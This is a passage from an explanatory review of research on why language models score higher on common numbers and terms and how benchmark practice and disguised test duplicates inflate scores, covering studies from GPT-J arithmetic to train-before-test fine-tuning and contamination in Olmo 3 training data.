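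The size of the accuracy gap between common and less common numbers is better evidence for the researchers' view. At 16 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy on hidden multiplication was 27 percent of its accuracy on ordinary multiplication. If it had recognized "#" as multiplication in some fraction of the prompts, regardless of the numbers, and then multiplied as usual, the gap should also have been 27 percent of the ordinary gap, or about 20 points. The actual gap was twice that. For addition, the mismatch was larger, with an expected gap of about 5 points and an actual gap of 38.5. Hiding the operation reduced accuracy by a larger proportion when the numbers were less common, which is hard to explain if the model was just recognizing a familiar task and then doing it as usual.

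Pattern matching with common numbers would explain this, but cruder shortcuts might too. A model that copied the second number would correctly answer every hidden multiplication whose first number is 1. If 1 was among the ten most common of the 100 first numbers, as seems likely, copying alone could widen the gap by as much as 10 points.

The revised study gives less support to the idea that the gap grows steadily. In hidden multiplication, accuracy rose from 2.0 to 5.2 percent and the gap from 10.2 to 21.1 points. But in hidden addition, accuracy and the gap both peaked with four demonstrations, at 21.8 percent and 34.7 points, and fell to 15.1 percent and 17.2 points with 16. The revised version dropped the first version's remark about the steady growth of a gap in hidden addition.

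### What a gap can show

Razeghi and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a few-shot score properly without looking at the training data, and that a claim of reasoning needs evidence that the model does about as well on less common terms as on common ones. They suggest that evaluators report the performance gap, perhaps only for terms above some minimum frequency. They write that a gap of zero may be necessary to show reasoning but is probably not sufficient. For example, a stored table of every product from 0 × 0 to 99 × 99 would have no gap even though it does no reasoning.

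Whether reasoning requires a zero gap depends on what "reasoning" means, which the researchers admit is ill-defined. A person who knows long multiplication may still make more mistakes with 83 than with 12 because they have had less practice with 83. We would say this person can multiply, but not perfectly reliably. By the same standard, GPT-J's large gap in multiplication is strong evidence that it lacked a dependable general method, but weaker evidence that it had no method at all.

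The study also doesn't show that frequency causes the gap, as the researchers acknowledge. Small and round numbers tend to be both common and easy to multiply, so a gap could appear even if frequency had no effect. Only experiments that separate frequency from ease can settle the question. The difficulty of the numbers clearly matters in newer models. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, multiplied the total number of digits in a problem by the number of nonzero digits, and found that accuracy fell sharply as the product rose. By that measure, 20 × 30 is half as hard as 23 × 38.

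Another possibility is that a model knows how to multiply but represents some numbers badly. In the revised study, Razeghi and colleagues reply that recognizing numbers is part of numerical reasoning, and that they doubt poor representation was the cause because GPT-J had seen every number in the tests millions of times. Later work weakens the second point. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) could read a number's value from a model's internal representation with nearly perfect accuracy. Yet the small remaining imprecision explained a large part of the models' errors in elementary arithmetic, and correcting the representations reduced those errors.

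Frequency does not seem to help every kind of model. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that computers can compare meanings, and found no clear, consistent advantage for common numbers. This is only weak evidence against the earlier result, because the researchers compared the more common half of the numbers with the less common half, a milder contrast than top and bottom tenths, and inferred frequency from the models' weights instead of counting it.

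### How newer models do on arithmetic

Simple addition is now too easy to show much effect of term frequency, so an evaluator who wants to measure that effect needs harder problems. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four newer models that, like GPT-J, had only been pretrained. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, which is not much larger than GPT-J, got 100 percent right, and the lowest score among the four was 98.5 percent.

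*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) asked models released by 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to add random numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Accuracy still fell well below 100 percent as the numbers got longer. The frequency of the numbers can't explain this, since a random 40-digit number has almost certainly never appeared in any corpus. Most errors in GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came from misaligning the numbers or carrying wrongly. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it processes digits in groups of three.

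Written reasoning greatly improves how well models multiply. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight leading models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Models that did little or no reasoning before answering got, on average, less than 60 percent of the way through the digits before their first mistake. Models that reasoned at length did much better, but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation. Such reasoning probably also makes the frequency of the original numbers matter less, because it breaks a long multiplication into steps with single digits, which are all extremely common in training text.

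By mid-2026, the best models could multiply much larger numbers than those in GPT-J's test. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, on problems up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. A year earlier, no model had solved that largest problem. But people like to type digits in order, so this product may well be in the training data, and random nine-digit numbers would have been a better test of calculation.

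Small models that answer directly still make many mistakes even when multiplying two-digit numbers. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five of them every possible pair, with no demonstrations. Google's Gemma-4-E2B multiplied 40 percent of the pairs correctly, not much better than GPT-J had done on its somewhat easier items. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B got 66.6 percent right on a set that also included one-digit numbers. Across the whole test, which went up to three digits by four, Qwen's wrong answers were off by only 1.1 percent on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, its digit still matched the correct one in being odd or even 92.7 percent of the time, against about 44 percent by chance. These near misses look more like faulty calculation than failed recall. Accuracies this low leave plenty of room for a frequency gap, but Bolton and colleagues analysed the errors by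 digit position and carrying, and did not count how often the numbers occur in the training data.

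## Does frequency itself cause the higher accuracy?

GPT-J's higher accuracy with common numbers might not be due to frequency itself. To find out, researchers have to compare terms that differ only in frequency, or change how often a term appears in a model's training data and then test the model on the same questions.

If common numbers are easier only because they tend to be small or round, the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers should disappear among numbers of similar size and roundness. Tokenizers also tend to keep a common term as one token and split a rare term into several, which could make rare terms harder to handle. If this alone causes the gap, it should disappear among terms with the same number of tokens.

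Models may also represent common terms more precisely than rare ones. The accuracy gap would then appear even in tasks with no answer to remember, and correcting the imprecise representations would shrink it. Frequency would still be the cause, but a high score on common terms wouldn't mean that the model had memorized the answers.

### Comparing like with like

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tried to separate the effect of frequency from that of difficulty on the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has not published those models' training data, so the researchers mostly estimated frequencies from C4, a public collection of web text.

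In one test, the models counted the words or letters in lists of 1 to 100 items. GPT-4's accuracy at counting words correlated at 0.84 with how common the right answer was and at 0.70 with its size. To keep the average size the same, the researchers then picked numbers at least twice as common as their neighbours and compared each with the two numbers on either side. The models were still much more accurate when the answer was the common number.

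This rules out the size of the numbers as the cause of the higher accuracy, but roundness could still explain it. The numbers that stand out from their neighbours are probably mostly round ones such as 30, and GPT-4 answered 30 when the list had 29 letters. A model that rounds its estimates will be correct more often when a list has 30 letters than when it has 29, even if it is no better at counting 30.

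McCoy and colleagues expected this pull towards common answers because, as in Bayes' rule, a model that is unsure of an answer should favour the candidate that was already more probable. They found the same pull when GPT-4 decoded messages with every letter shifted 13 places along the alphabet. It decoded 51 percent of ordinary sentences correctly, but only 13 percent of sentences with improbable words in a scrambled order. In a sentence about a bridge, it wrongly changed "owl" to "own". When GPT-4 could hardly decode a cipher, it sometimes produced a famous quotation, such as "To be or not to be". A preference for common answers therefore raises accuracy on some items and lowers it on others.

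The study also compared common tasks with similar but rarer ones. These are GPT-4's results:

| Common task | Accuracy (percent) | Rarer task | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of three letters | 76 | Decode a shift of two letters | 2 |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0 |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80 | Sort words in reverse | 32 |
| Join the first letters of words | 76 | Join the second letters of words | 3 |

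Difficulty is a poor explanation for the accuracy gaps in the first two rows. Shifting by two letters is no harder than shifting by three, but explanations of ciphers often use a shift of three because Julius Caesar did. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 is common because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Sorting in reverse order might be harder in itself, but GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending and descending order, and the two orders appear about equally often in C4.

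Every word in the acronym task, including the answer, had seven letters and two tokens, so the number of tokens can't explain why the models were more accurate when the answer was a common word. GPT-4 was right 76 percent of the time with common answers and 67 percent with rare ones. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 39 and 18 percent. Tokenization does have a separate effect on arithmetic. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) cites Singh and Strouse (2024), who found that a leading model's accuracy depended on how it split numbers into tokens.

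### A task with nothing to recall

In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) designed tasks that no model could have memorized. In the simplest task, the prompt contains a string of random tokens, some other random tokens, and then the start of the first string again. The model has to complete the repeated string. They tested Llama models and Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. Every Pythia model with at least 410 million weights got 93 percent or more right, so this form of in-context learning can't be only recall of training data.

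Accuracy still depended on which tokens the string contained. Counting every token in the training data would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used each token's position in the model's vocabulary as a proxy for its frequency. The program that builds the vocabulary adds common sequences of letters first, so later tokens are usually rarer. The models copied later tokens less accurately, and the correlation between position and accuracy was −0.76 for the largest Pythia model.

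This result is good evidence for the representation explanation, because copying one token should be no harder than copying another, each item is exactly one token, and there is no answer to remember. But the proxy is rough. The models also copied common whole words better than tokens from any part of the vocabulary, so part of the effect may come from whether a token is a word or a fragment.

Two studies of models' internal representations fit this explanation. Kadlčík and colleagues reduced arithmetic errors by correcting imprecise representations of numbers, although one model they examined, OLMo 2 32B, didn't represent numbers in the usual pattern. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examines how OLMo models represent relations such as the one between a country and its currency. The more often the two terms had occurred together in the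 pretraining data, the better a simple linear formula captured the link between them inside the model (correlation 0.82).

Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither mere memorization nor a general rule that works on any material. Their results on harder tasks support the second point. When the answer in every demonstration was the second of four random tokens, the largest Pythia model followed the pattern on only 22.4 percent of new items, about what picking one of the four at random would achieve. When the answer was always the last token, it scored 90.1 percent.

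### Changing the training data

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured the correlation between frequency and accuracy on factual questions and also ran an experiment. For a question asking where the poet Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, on trivia questions with four demonstrations. Its accuracy rose from 25 percent on questions with about 10 such documents to over 55 percent on those with about 10,000.

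Questions about rare facts did not seem to be harder in general. On a second set of questions, people were most accurate when the fact was rare. But they could read the relevant text as they answered, so their accuracy shows that the questions were clear, not that the facts were equally easy to remember.

The researchers then trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, deleted every document linked to a sample of trivia questions, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. On questions that had few, the two models performed similarly because the first had also done badly. The deletion removed about 30 percent of C4, and the second model trained for 30 percent fewer steps, so less training overall may explain part of the drop. The experiment also can't show how much accuracy would change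 if a fact appeared twice as often, because it removed all the linked documents.

Because retraining takes a lot of compute, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) estimated causal effects without it in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*. They studied 32 models of the same type as Google's BERT (2018), which fill in blanks in sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in ___". For each subject, they compared the candidate answer that appeared with it most often in the training text with the next most common candidate, and adjusted for how often each pair appeared together.

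When an answer was the one that appeared most often with the subject in the training text, this raised the chance that BERT-base would choose it by 18.5 percentage points. Having the exact sentence in the training text raised the chance by only 3 points. The test included sentences that called for a different answer, such as "Paris is not the capital of ___", so favoring the most frequent pairing causes errors as well as correct answers. The estimates assume that the researchers accounted for everything that affects both the word counts and the model's choice, which nobody can check. The effect of frequency also varied between similar models, and was 5.8 points in a version of RoBERTa that the researchers trained themselves.

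The clearest causal evidence comes from *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained small models from scratch, so they could set the frequencies themselves. The models had to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is larger, but France appears about three times as often in OLMo-2's training data. The researchers drew their text from that data and added a small number of solved comparisons.

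Early in training, the models chose whichever country they had seen more often. Later they tended to choose the country in a particular position in the question. With enough solved comparisons, they learned to pick the right one. When the researchers made all countries about equally common in the ordinary text, the early preference for common countries became much weaker. It nearly disappeared when they evened out the solved comparisons as well, and the models learned the correct method sooner.

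The questions were the same throughout, so differences in difficulty or tokenization can't explain the change. The preference never vanished completely under natural frequencies, and even late in training, the models were more accurate when the right answer was the more common country. Larger OLMo-2 models, with up to 32 billion weights, went through the phases in the same order, although some phases were missing for some tasks and model sizes.

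These experiments show that frequency affects which of two names a model picks, but not that it caused GPT-J's accuracy gap in multiplication, where the model had to produce a number that was not in the question.

### The number zero

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, came closer to a causal test for arithmetic by controlling how often a model practised with zero. They pretrained a GPT-2-sized model, with 124 million weights, on web text stripped of mathematical symbols and nearly all digits, but not number words. They then trained it on 10,000 short problems such as 3 + 4 − 2 = 5. None of these used zero as a number, although the digit 0 could appear at the end of an answer such as 10.

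The model failed on problems involving zero, such as 3 − 3 = 0. The researchers then repeated the arithmetic training, mixing in between 1 and 1,024 problems involving zero. Accuracy on new problems involving zero passed 60 percent with 64 of these examples and 90 percent with 1,024. A model of the same size without any pretraining also improved, but it needed more examples.

To measure what pretraining was worth, Zeng and colleagues asked how many examples it saved. Suppose the pretrained model reaches some accuracy with N examples of zero. They estimated the number M that the other model would need to reach the same accuracy, by interpolating between the amounts they had tested. The saving is then:

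saving = 1 − N/M

For instance, if the pretrained model needed 64 examples and the other model needed 128, pretraining would have halved the number of examples needed. The average reduction was 48.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 41.2 to 55.9 percent). The pretraining text contained almost no written arithmetic, so the benefit can't have come from memorized sums.

Zeng and colleagues call these examples "few-shot", but the model is trained on them rather than shown them in a prompt. The result therefore measures how much pretraining speeds up later training, not how many demonstrations pretraining could replace.

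The experiment shows that training on a number can cause higher accuracy on it, but also that frequency isn't the only factor. When the researchers held out each of the other digits in turn, the model did much better on digits in the middle of the range, such as 4 and 5, than on 0 or 9. It had trained equally little on each, so the difference must come from the digits themselves. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the model can work out a missing digit from its neighbours on both sides, whereas 0 and 9 have neighbours on only one side.

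Extra practice can also teach a model more than the answers to particular problems. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a version of OLMo-2-1B pretrained with added experimental data, including mathematical reasoning problems. This version did better than the original model and solved problems that needed more steps than any in its training data.

### Why similar text is not enough

Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, found little sign that models do better on tests that resemble their training data. One might expect such an effect if frequent terms help. They tested three models on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection of difficult tests, and measured each task's similarity to the models' pretraining data in six ways. These included overlap in pairs of words, closeness in meaning and how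 predictable the text was to a model.

None of the measures correlated with the scores to a statistically significant degree. For Pythia-6.9B with no demonstrations, the correlation with the word-pair measure was only −0.06. Within each task, the questions Pythia got right were no closer to any document in the Pile than those it got wrong.

This is weaker evidence against a link than it sounds, because with fewer than 20 tasks and many comparisons, only a correlation of at least about 0.7 would have counted as significant. One correlation came close, at 0.67. Flan-T5 XL, which had extra training on following instructions, did better on tasks whose word pairs were more like those in its pretraining data. Yauney and colleagues say that they have not disproved the idea.

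When the task stayed the same, accuracy was linked to familiarity with the text. Pythia could tell which of two online forums a post came from, and it did this best in English, the main language of its training data. But it did no better than guessing at telling whether a post dated from before or after noon, although the text was just as familiar. Differences in difficulty between tasks can easily hide the effect of familiarity, so an evaluator can't correct a benchmark score for prior knowledge simply by measuring how much the benchmark resembles the training data.

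### Which tasks depend most on frequency?

The evidence for frequency effects is strongest for recall of facts. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) found that factual recall also follows the training data most closely. They compared trivia questions with exam questions, translation and the school maths problems in GSM8K, using Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. For each task, they paired phrases in the questions with related phrases in the answers, then counted how often each pair appeared in the same document in the Pile. From these counts they calculated how strongly each question phrase predicted its answer phrase, and checked whether the model's probabilities followed the same order.

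The match between the models' probabilities and the counts was strongest for trivia, weaker for exam questions and not significant for translation. Larger models did better on all four tasks, but their probabilities followed the counts more closely only for trivia. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that larger models improve at trivia by memorizing more, and at the other tasks by generalizing more.

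That conclusion is weakly supported for maths. The study treats any departure from the counts as generalization, so a model that guesses would also seem to generalize. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5 percent of the GSM8K problems, so their results can't show how a model that is good at maths depends on its training data.

Larger models do better on rare facts, but accuracy improves slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend in the BLOOM models' accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant training documents, and estimated that a model would need around a quadrillion weights to answer them well. This is a long extrapolation from models released in 2022. Giving a model a document that contains the answer was more promising, and made its accuracy depend less on how often the fact had appeared in training.

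When a task can be worked out step by step, written reasoning can remove much of the frequency effect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated part of the earlier study with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. The model joined the first letters of words correctly 100 percent of the time and the second letters 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 76 and 3 percent for GPT-4. It also did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the other tasks.

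Some of those gaps returned when the items were harder. When all the words began with "i", o1-preview sorted them much better in alphabetical order than in reverse. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47 percent for the least probable sentences to 92 percent for the most probable. It also used far more reasoning tokens on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, even though its accuracy was almost the same. Newer models may do better on all of these tasks, but even if their accuracy no longer shows an effect of frequency, the amount of reasoning they need still could.

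## How much can practice on a task raise a score when no test item was seen?

A model may have practiced on thousands of similar problems in training without seeing any test item. Such practice seems to explain leads of about 7 and 19 percentage points on two of the most prominent benchmarks of 2022 to 2024.

These estimates come from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who compared 56 open models with 70 million to 70 billion weights. All were base models, whose developers reported no separate fine-tuning stage. The benchmarks were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, the school-level word problems, both with five demonstrations in the prompt.

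### Newer models against older ones

The researchers divided the models into those from before November 2023 and those from after. Around that time, developers began to describe training that also prepares models for benchmarks. The makers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 added instruction data (requests paired with good responses) to pretraining. Google and Meta chose the mix of pretraining text for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by comparing how models trained on different mixes scored on benchmarks.

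A fair comparison also has to allow for computation, which the researchers estimated as 6 × weights × training tokens. Llama 2 70B, with 2 trillion training tokens, comes to 8.4 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. Llama 3 8B has far fewer weights but 15 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.2 × 10^23, so the two count as near equals. The researchers then fitted this formula to the scores:

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N

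Here r is the accuracy of guessing, C is the computation, and c is the value of log C at which models start to beat guessing. Above c, accuracy rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models with the same computation. This lead was just over 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

### Giving every model the same practice

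That lead could reflect better methods or more practice, and most of the newer models' training data is secret. So the researchers gave every model the same extra practice and tested them again. This approach requires access to a model's weights but not to its training data.

The practice material for MMLU was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K it was about 600,000 maths problems from two public collections. Each model was fine-tuned on this material for three passes. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, often from guessing to scores at least ten points higher, and afterwards the newer models had no significant lead on either test. Accuracy still rose with computation, so the fine-tuning hadn't made every model equally accurate.

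To check the method, the researchers created an advantage and then tried to remove it. They took only older models, fine-tuned a copy of each on the practice material once, and compared the copies with the originals. The copies led by slightly more than the newer models had. When the researchers then fine-tuned both groups in the usual way, the lead vanished. In a related check, a classifier tried to tell newer models from older ones using only their computation and GSM8K score. It was right 73.9 percent of the time, but only 52.5 percent, barely better than chance, when the older models had practised.

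Fine-tuning on the MMLU practice material also removed the newer models' lead on the multiple-choice versions of ARC and HellaSwag, so practice with the same kind of question seems to be enough. On MMLU itself, scoring each answer by its probability instead of listing the options made the newer models' lead small and statistically insignificant. Their higher MMLU scores therefore came mostly from being better at multiple choice rather than from knowing more.

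There is no such check for GSM8K, where the model has to work out a number. Practice with 600,000 maths problems may teach a model how to solve problems as well as how to present the answer. Equal practice would remove a newer model's lead in either case, so the disappearance of the 19-point lead doesn't show that the lead came only from familiarity with the test.

Giving every model the same practice also changed which ones looked good. Before the practice, every Pythia model was no better than guessing and the Qwen 1.5 models seemed clearly superior, but afterwards both families improved with computation in a similar way. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the ranking, and one moved by 21.

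Practice can even make an ability seem to appear suddenly as models grow. The older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 10^22 operations, the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 practice questions, they began to do so at about 6 × 10^20, the scale of Pythia 410M. The smaller models could evidently learn the task, but five demonstrations were not enough.

### Newer and harder benchmarks

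A new or restricted benchmark should contain few items that models have already seen, but the models may still have practiced the task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the same models on GPQA, whose publishers restrict access to the questions, and on MuSR, which was then new. Newer models scored higher than older ones on both, but the difference disappeared after multiple-choice practice.

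On three other tests, newer models' lead shrank without disappearing. It fell by 40 percent on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and was no longer statistically significant. It remained significant on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The practice material may have been a poor match, since MMLU Pro has ten options per question and most practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. Newer models may also really be somewhat better at harder problems.

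*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, using each benchmark's own training set for practice. It measured how closely the benchmarks agreed on the order of the models with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average tau rose from 0.52 without practice to 0.76 with it, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

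If practice only added noise, the rankings should have agreed less. Zhang and colleagues conclude that scores after practice reflect a general property of each model, which they call its potential. But they left out six benchmarks because of problems during fine-tuning, such as over a fifth of the models failing to improve, so the result applies to tests for which fine-tuning works.

### What equal practice costs and assumes

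Fine-tuning all the models took Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues about 10,000 hours on H100 processors, compared with about 400 hours for the evaluations. An evaluator also needs enough practice material, which can be expensive or unavailable.

The size of the gain also depends on the practice material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, varied by over 16 points depending on the dataset. An evaluator could therefore change a model's adjusted score substantially by choosing different practice material.

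Wang and Heckel's method needs only one solved example. The model first trains on that example until it has learned what kind of answer the test requires. It then answers each test question many times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority, without using the correct answers. On MATH500, the choice of example changed final accuracy by less than 1 point, and accuracy was about as high on questions left out of training. In a trial on GSM8K, the whole procedure took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary evaluation, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning.

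The majority answer can be wrong, though. When Wang and Heckel skipped the solved example on a test of medical diagnosis, one model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93 percent of the time. The method also doesn't suit programming, where agreement between answers is weak evidence that the code works.

They used the method to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other developers had trained further for reasoning. The further-trained versions led by an average of 27 points in published results, but this lead almost disappeared after equal practice. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model's answers, still stayed ahead. A lead that remains after equal practice is better evidence of a real improvement.

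Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues go further and argue that newer models led because they had practised more. This holds only if practice eventually stops helping and the fine-tuning was long enough for every model to reach that point. Otherwise a model with earlier practice would still be ahead. As evidence, they note that the older models caught up, but this is somewhat circular because the catching up is also the result they want to explain. The advantage they created themselves is better evidence, because they knew that those two groups differed only in practice.

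The causal interpretation also assumes that fine-tuning after pretraining has much the same effect as practice mixed into pretraining. If both assumptions hold, practice accounts for 7.1 points of the newer models' lead on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K. The estimated effect of everything else is close to zero, but on GSM8K it has a standard error of 3.2 points, so other improvements worth up to about 6 points could have gone undetected.

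### Finding test problems in disguise

Practice is hardest to distinguish from contamination when a training problem is a test problem in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for such problems in Olmo 3's training data. They converted each text they searched into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and selected the training texts closest to each test item. A language model then judged up to 100 candidates per item from each of five training datasets, and a stronger model rechecked those it flagged.

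They found at least one duplicate for every short Python exercise in MBPP and for 76 percent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. They call these figures lower bounds because they searched only 1 percent of the pretraining data and the first judge missed some duplicates that people had identified.

The MBPP figure looks solid, since 90 percent of its items had a duplicate among the very closest matches. The CodeForces figure is less certain. Each problem had up to 500 candidate pairs, but only about 1,150 pairs in total, fewer than three per problem, passed both checks. If the judges had wrongly accepted one pair in 200, errors alone could account for that number. The second check makes this unlikely, but the researchers' comparison with human labels covered only 190 pairs, too few to rule it out.

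Many of the duplicates have different problem statements but the same algorithm. One MBPP exercise asks for the largest surplus of 0s over 1s in any stretch of a string such as 11000010001. The researchers matched it with a training problem that asks for the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. If each 0 counts as 1 and each 1 as −1, the two problems are the same. About 63 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 43 percent of the MBPP duplicates were of this type.

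This helps explain why no standard filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates. The filters used for GPT-3, GPT-4 and Olmo 3 each removed about 6 percent of the CodeForces duplicates, and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.8 percent. These figures slightly understate how much the filters can catch, because the Olmo team had already filtered the data, presumably removing some of the duplicates that text matching can find.

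*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a filter that looks for runs of eight tokens shared with test items, and acknowledges that it will not find paraphrased or translated items. But *Apertus* (2025), a report on multilingual models, describes finding hundreds of translated test problems with the same kind of matching. Yet decontaminating one set of fine-tuning data changed the average score on 13 benchmarks only from 44.2 to 44.3 percent. Either the matching items had hardly raised the score, or enough similar material remained to raise it about as much.

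Filters can also compare meanings. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes one that first matches text and then searches for training examples with embeddings close to those of test items. But close embeddings are only a rough guide to duplication. In Spiesberger and colleagues' search, 15 to 40 percent of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 (out of 1) were not duplicates. A strict threshold will miss disguised test problems, and loosening it will delete ordinary training material on the same subject.

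### Training on disguised test problems

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MuSR's murder mysteries, and its score on the other half rose by about 20 points. Training on the original test items raised the score just as much. Training on the most similar texts that weren't duplicates changed it by less than 3 points.

Such a large gain makes sense for MuSR because its mysteries all follow one plan, with two suspects and clues about means, motive and opportunity, so a routine that solves one should help with the rest. The gain also depended partly on the quality of the solutions in the training examples. Accuracy reached 86 or 87 percent with solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, and about 82 percent with solutions from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

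The same experiment showed a much smaller effect on MBPP and ZebraLogic. Training on duplicates of half of MBPP raised accuracy on the unseen half from 46.4 to 53.6 percent, but each figure has a standard error of 3.4 points. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles gave no gain, and one kind of rewording lowered accuracy by 8.5 points. The ZebraLogic result is hard to interpret because many of the "unseen" puzzles were already in Olmo 3's training data.

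These experiments used far more duplicates than a real training set would contain, so the researchers also estimated a natural rate. For a typical MBPP item, about 40 percent of the closest 0.1 percent of training texts were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 texts overall. They then fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, replacing 500 of them with four reworded versions of each of 125 MuSR items. After ten passes through the data, the models' accuracy on the other 125 items was:

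| Model | No duplicates (percent) | Reworded duplicates (percent) | Exact duplicates (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

With reworded duplicates, each model scored 10 to 11 points higher than its comparison model. For Olmo 3, part of this gap arose because the comparison model's accuracy fell from 57.4 percent after five passes to 51.0 percent after ten. The duplicates had made no difference after five passes. The Qwen results are more convincing because their comparison models improved during training.

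However, the "natural" rate seems high for MuSR. It comes from MBPP, whose simple exercises are widespread, while the researchers found no duplicates of MuSR items in the data they searched. They also included all 125 items at once, each at that rate, so murder mysteries made up 5 percent of the training examples. The experiment shows what would happen if MuSR were as common in training data as basic Python exercises, but it is weaker evidence about published MuSR scores.

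### Do the gains carry over to other tests?

Spiesberger and colleagues call the gains shallow because they mostly didn't extend to related benchmarks. They describe this as weak evidence because their comparison tests were imperfect. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective puzzles they paired with MuSR, and they paired ZebraLogic with ARC, whose science questions aren't logic puzzles.

The gains did carry over from MBPP to HumanEval, another set of Python exercises. This was the best-matched comparison and the one where transfer was easiest to detect. Training Olmo 3 on duplicates of MBPP items raised its HumanEval accuracy from 55.3 to 67.0 percent, a larger gain than on MBPP itself. The researchers recommend reporting, alongside each main benchmark, a related one on which the model scores well above chance.

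*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a broader form of transfer. The researchers chose pretraining documents for their similarity to examples from benchmarks' training sets, and compared results across more than 500 models. Models trained on these documents did as well as models trained with 2.1 times the computation on DCLM-Baseline, a strong public dataset. When the researchers chose documents to match a varied set of other benchmarks instead, the models still matched or beat the baselines on the evaluation tests. Preparing for many kinds of test seems to teach skills useful beyond those tests, even if practising on one kind of murder mystery doesn't.

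### Is practice an unfair advantage?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare benchmarks to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organizers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers think banning practice for benchmarks would be equally hopeless, because nobody can reliably detect such practice. They would rather give every model the same preparation.

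When a score is read as a measure of skill, there is a strong case for treating gains from practice as legitimate, because subtracting them would subtract the skill itself. A model that has learned arithmetic from a million solved sums can add, just as a pupil can. Likewise, a programmer who recognizes a familiar algorithm in an unfamiliar problem is showing skill, and many of the CodeForces "duplicates" would require that kind of recognition.

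Even on this reading, practice can make a score misleading if it improves something other than the skill the test is meant to measure. MMLU is meant to test knowledge, but newer models did better on it because they were better at multiple choice. Similarly, if a model had learned only the routine behind MuSR's mysteries, its MuSR score would be legitimate but wouldn't show that it was good at reasoning in general. Whether practice is a problem then depends on how far its benefits extend, which researchers can test.

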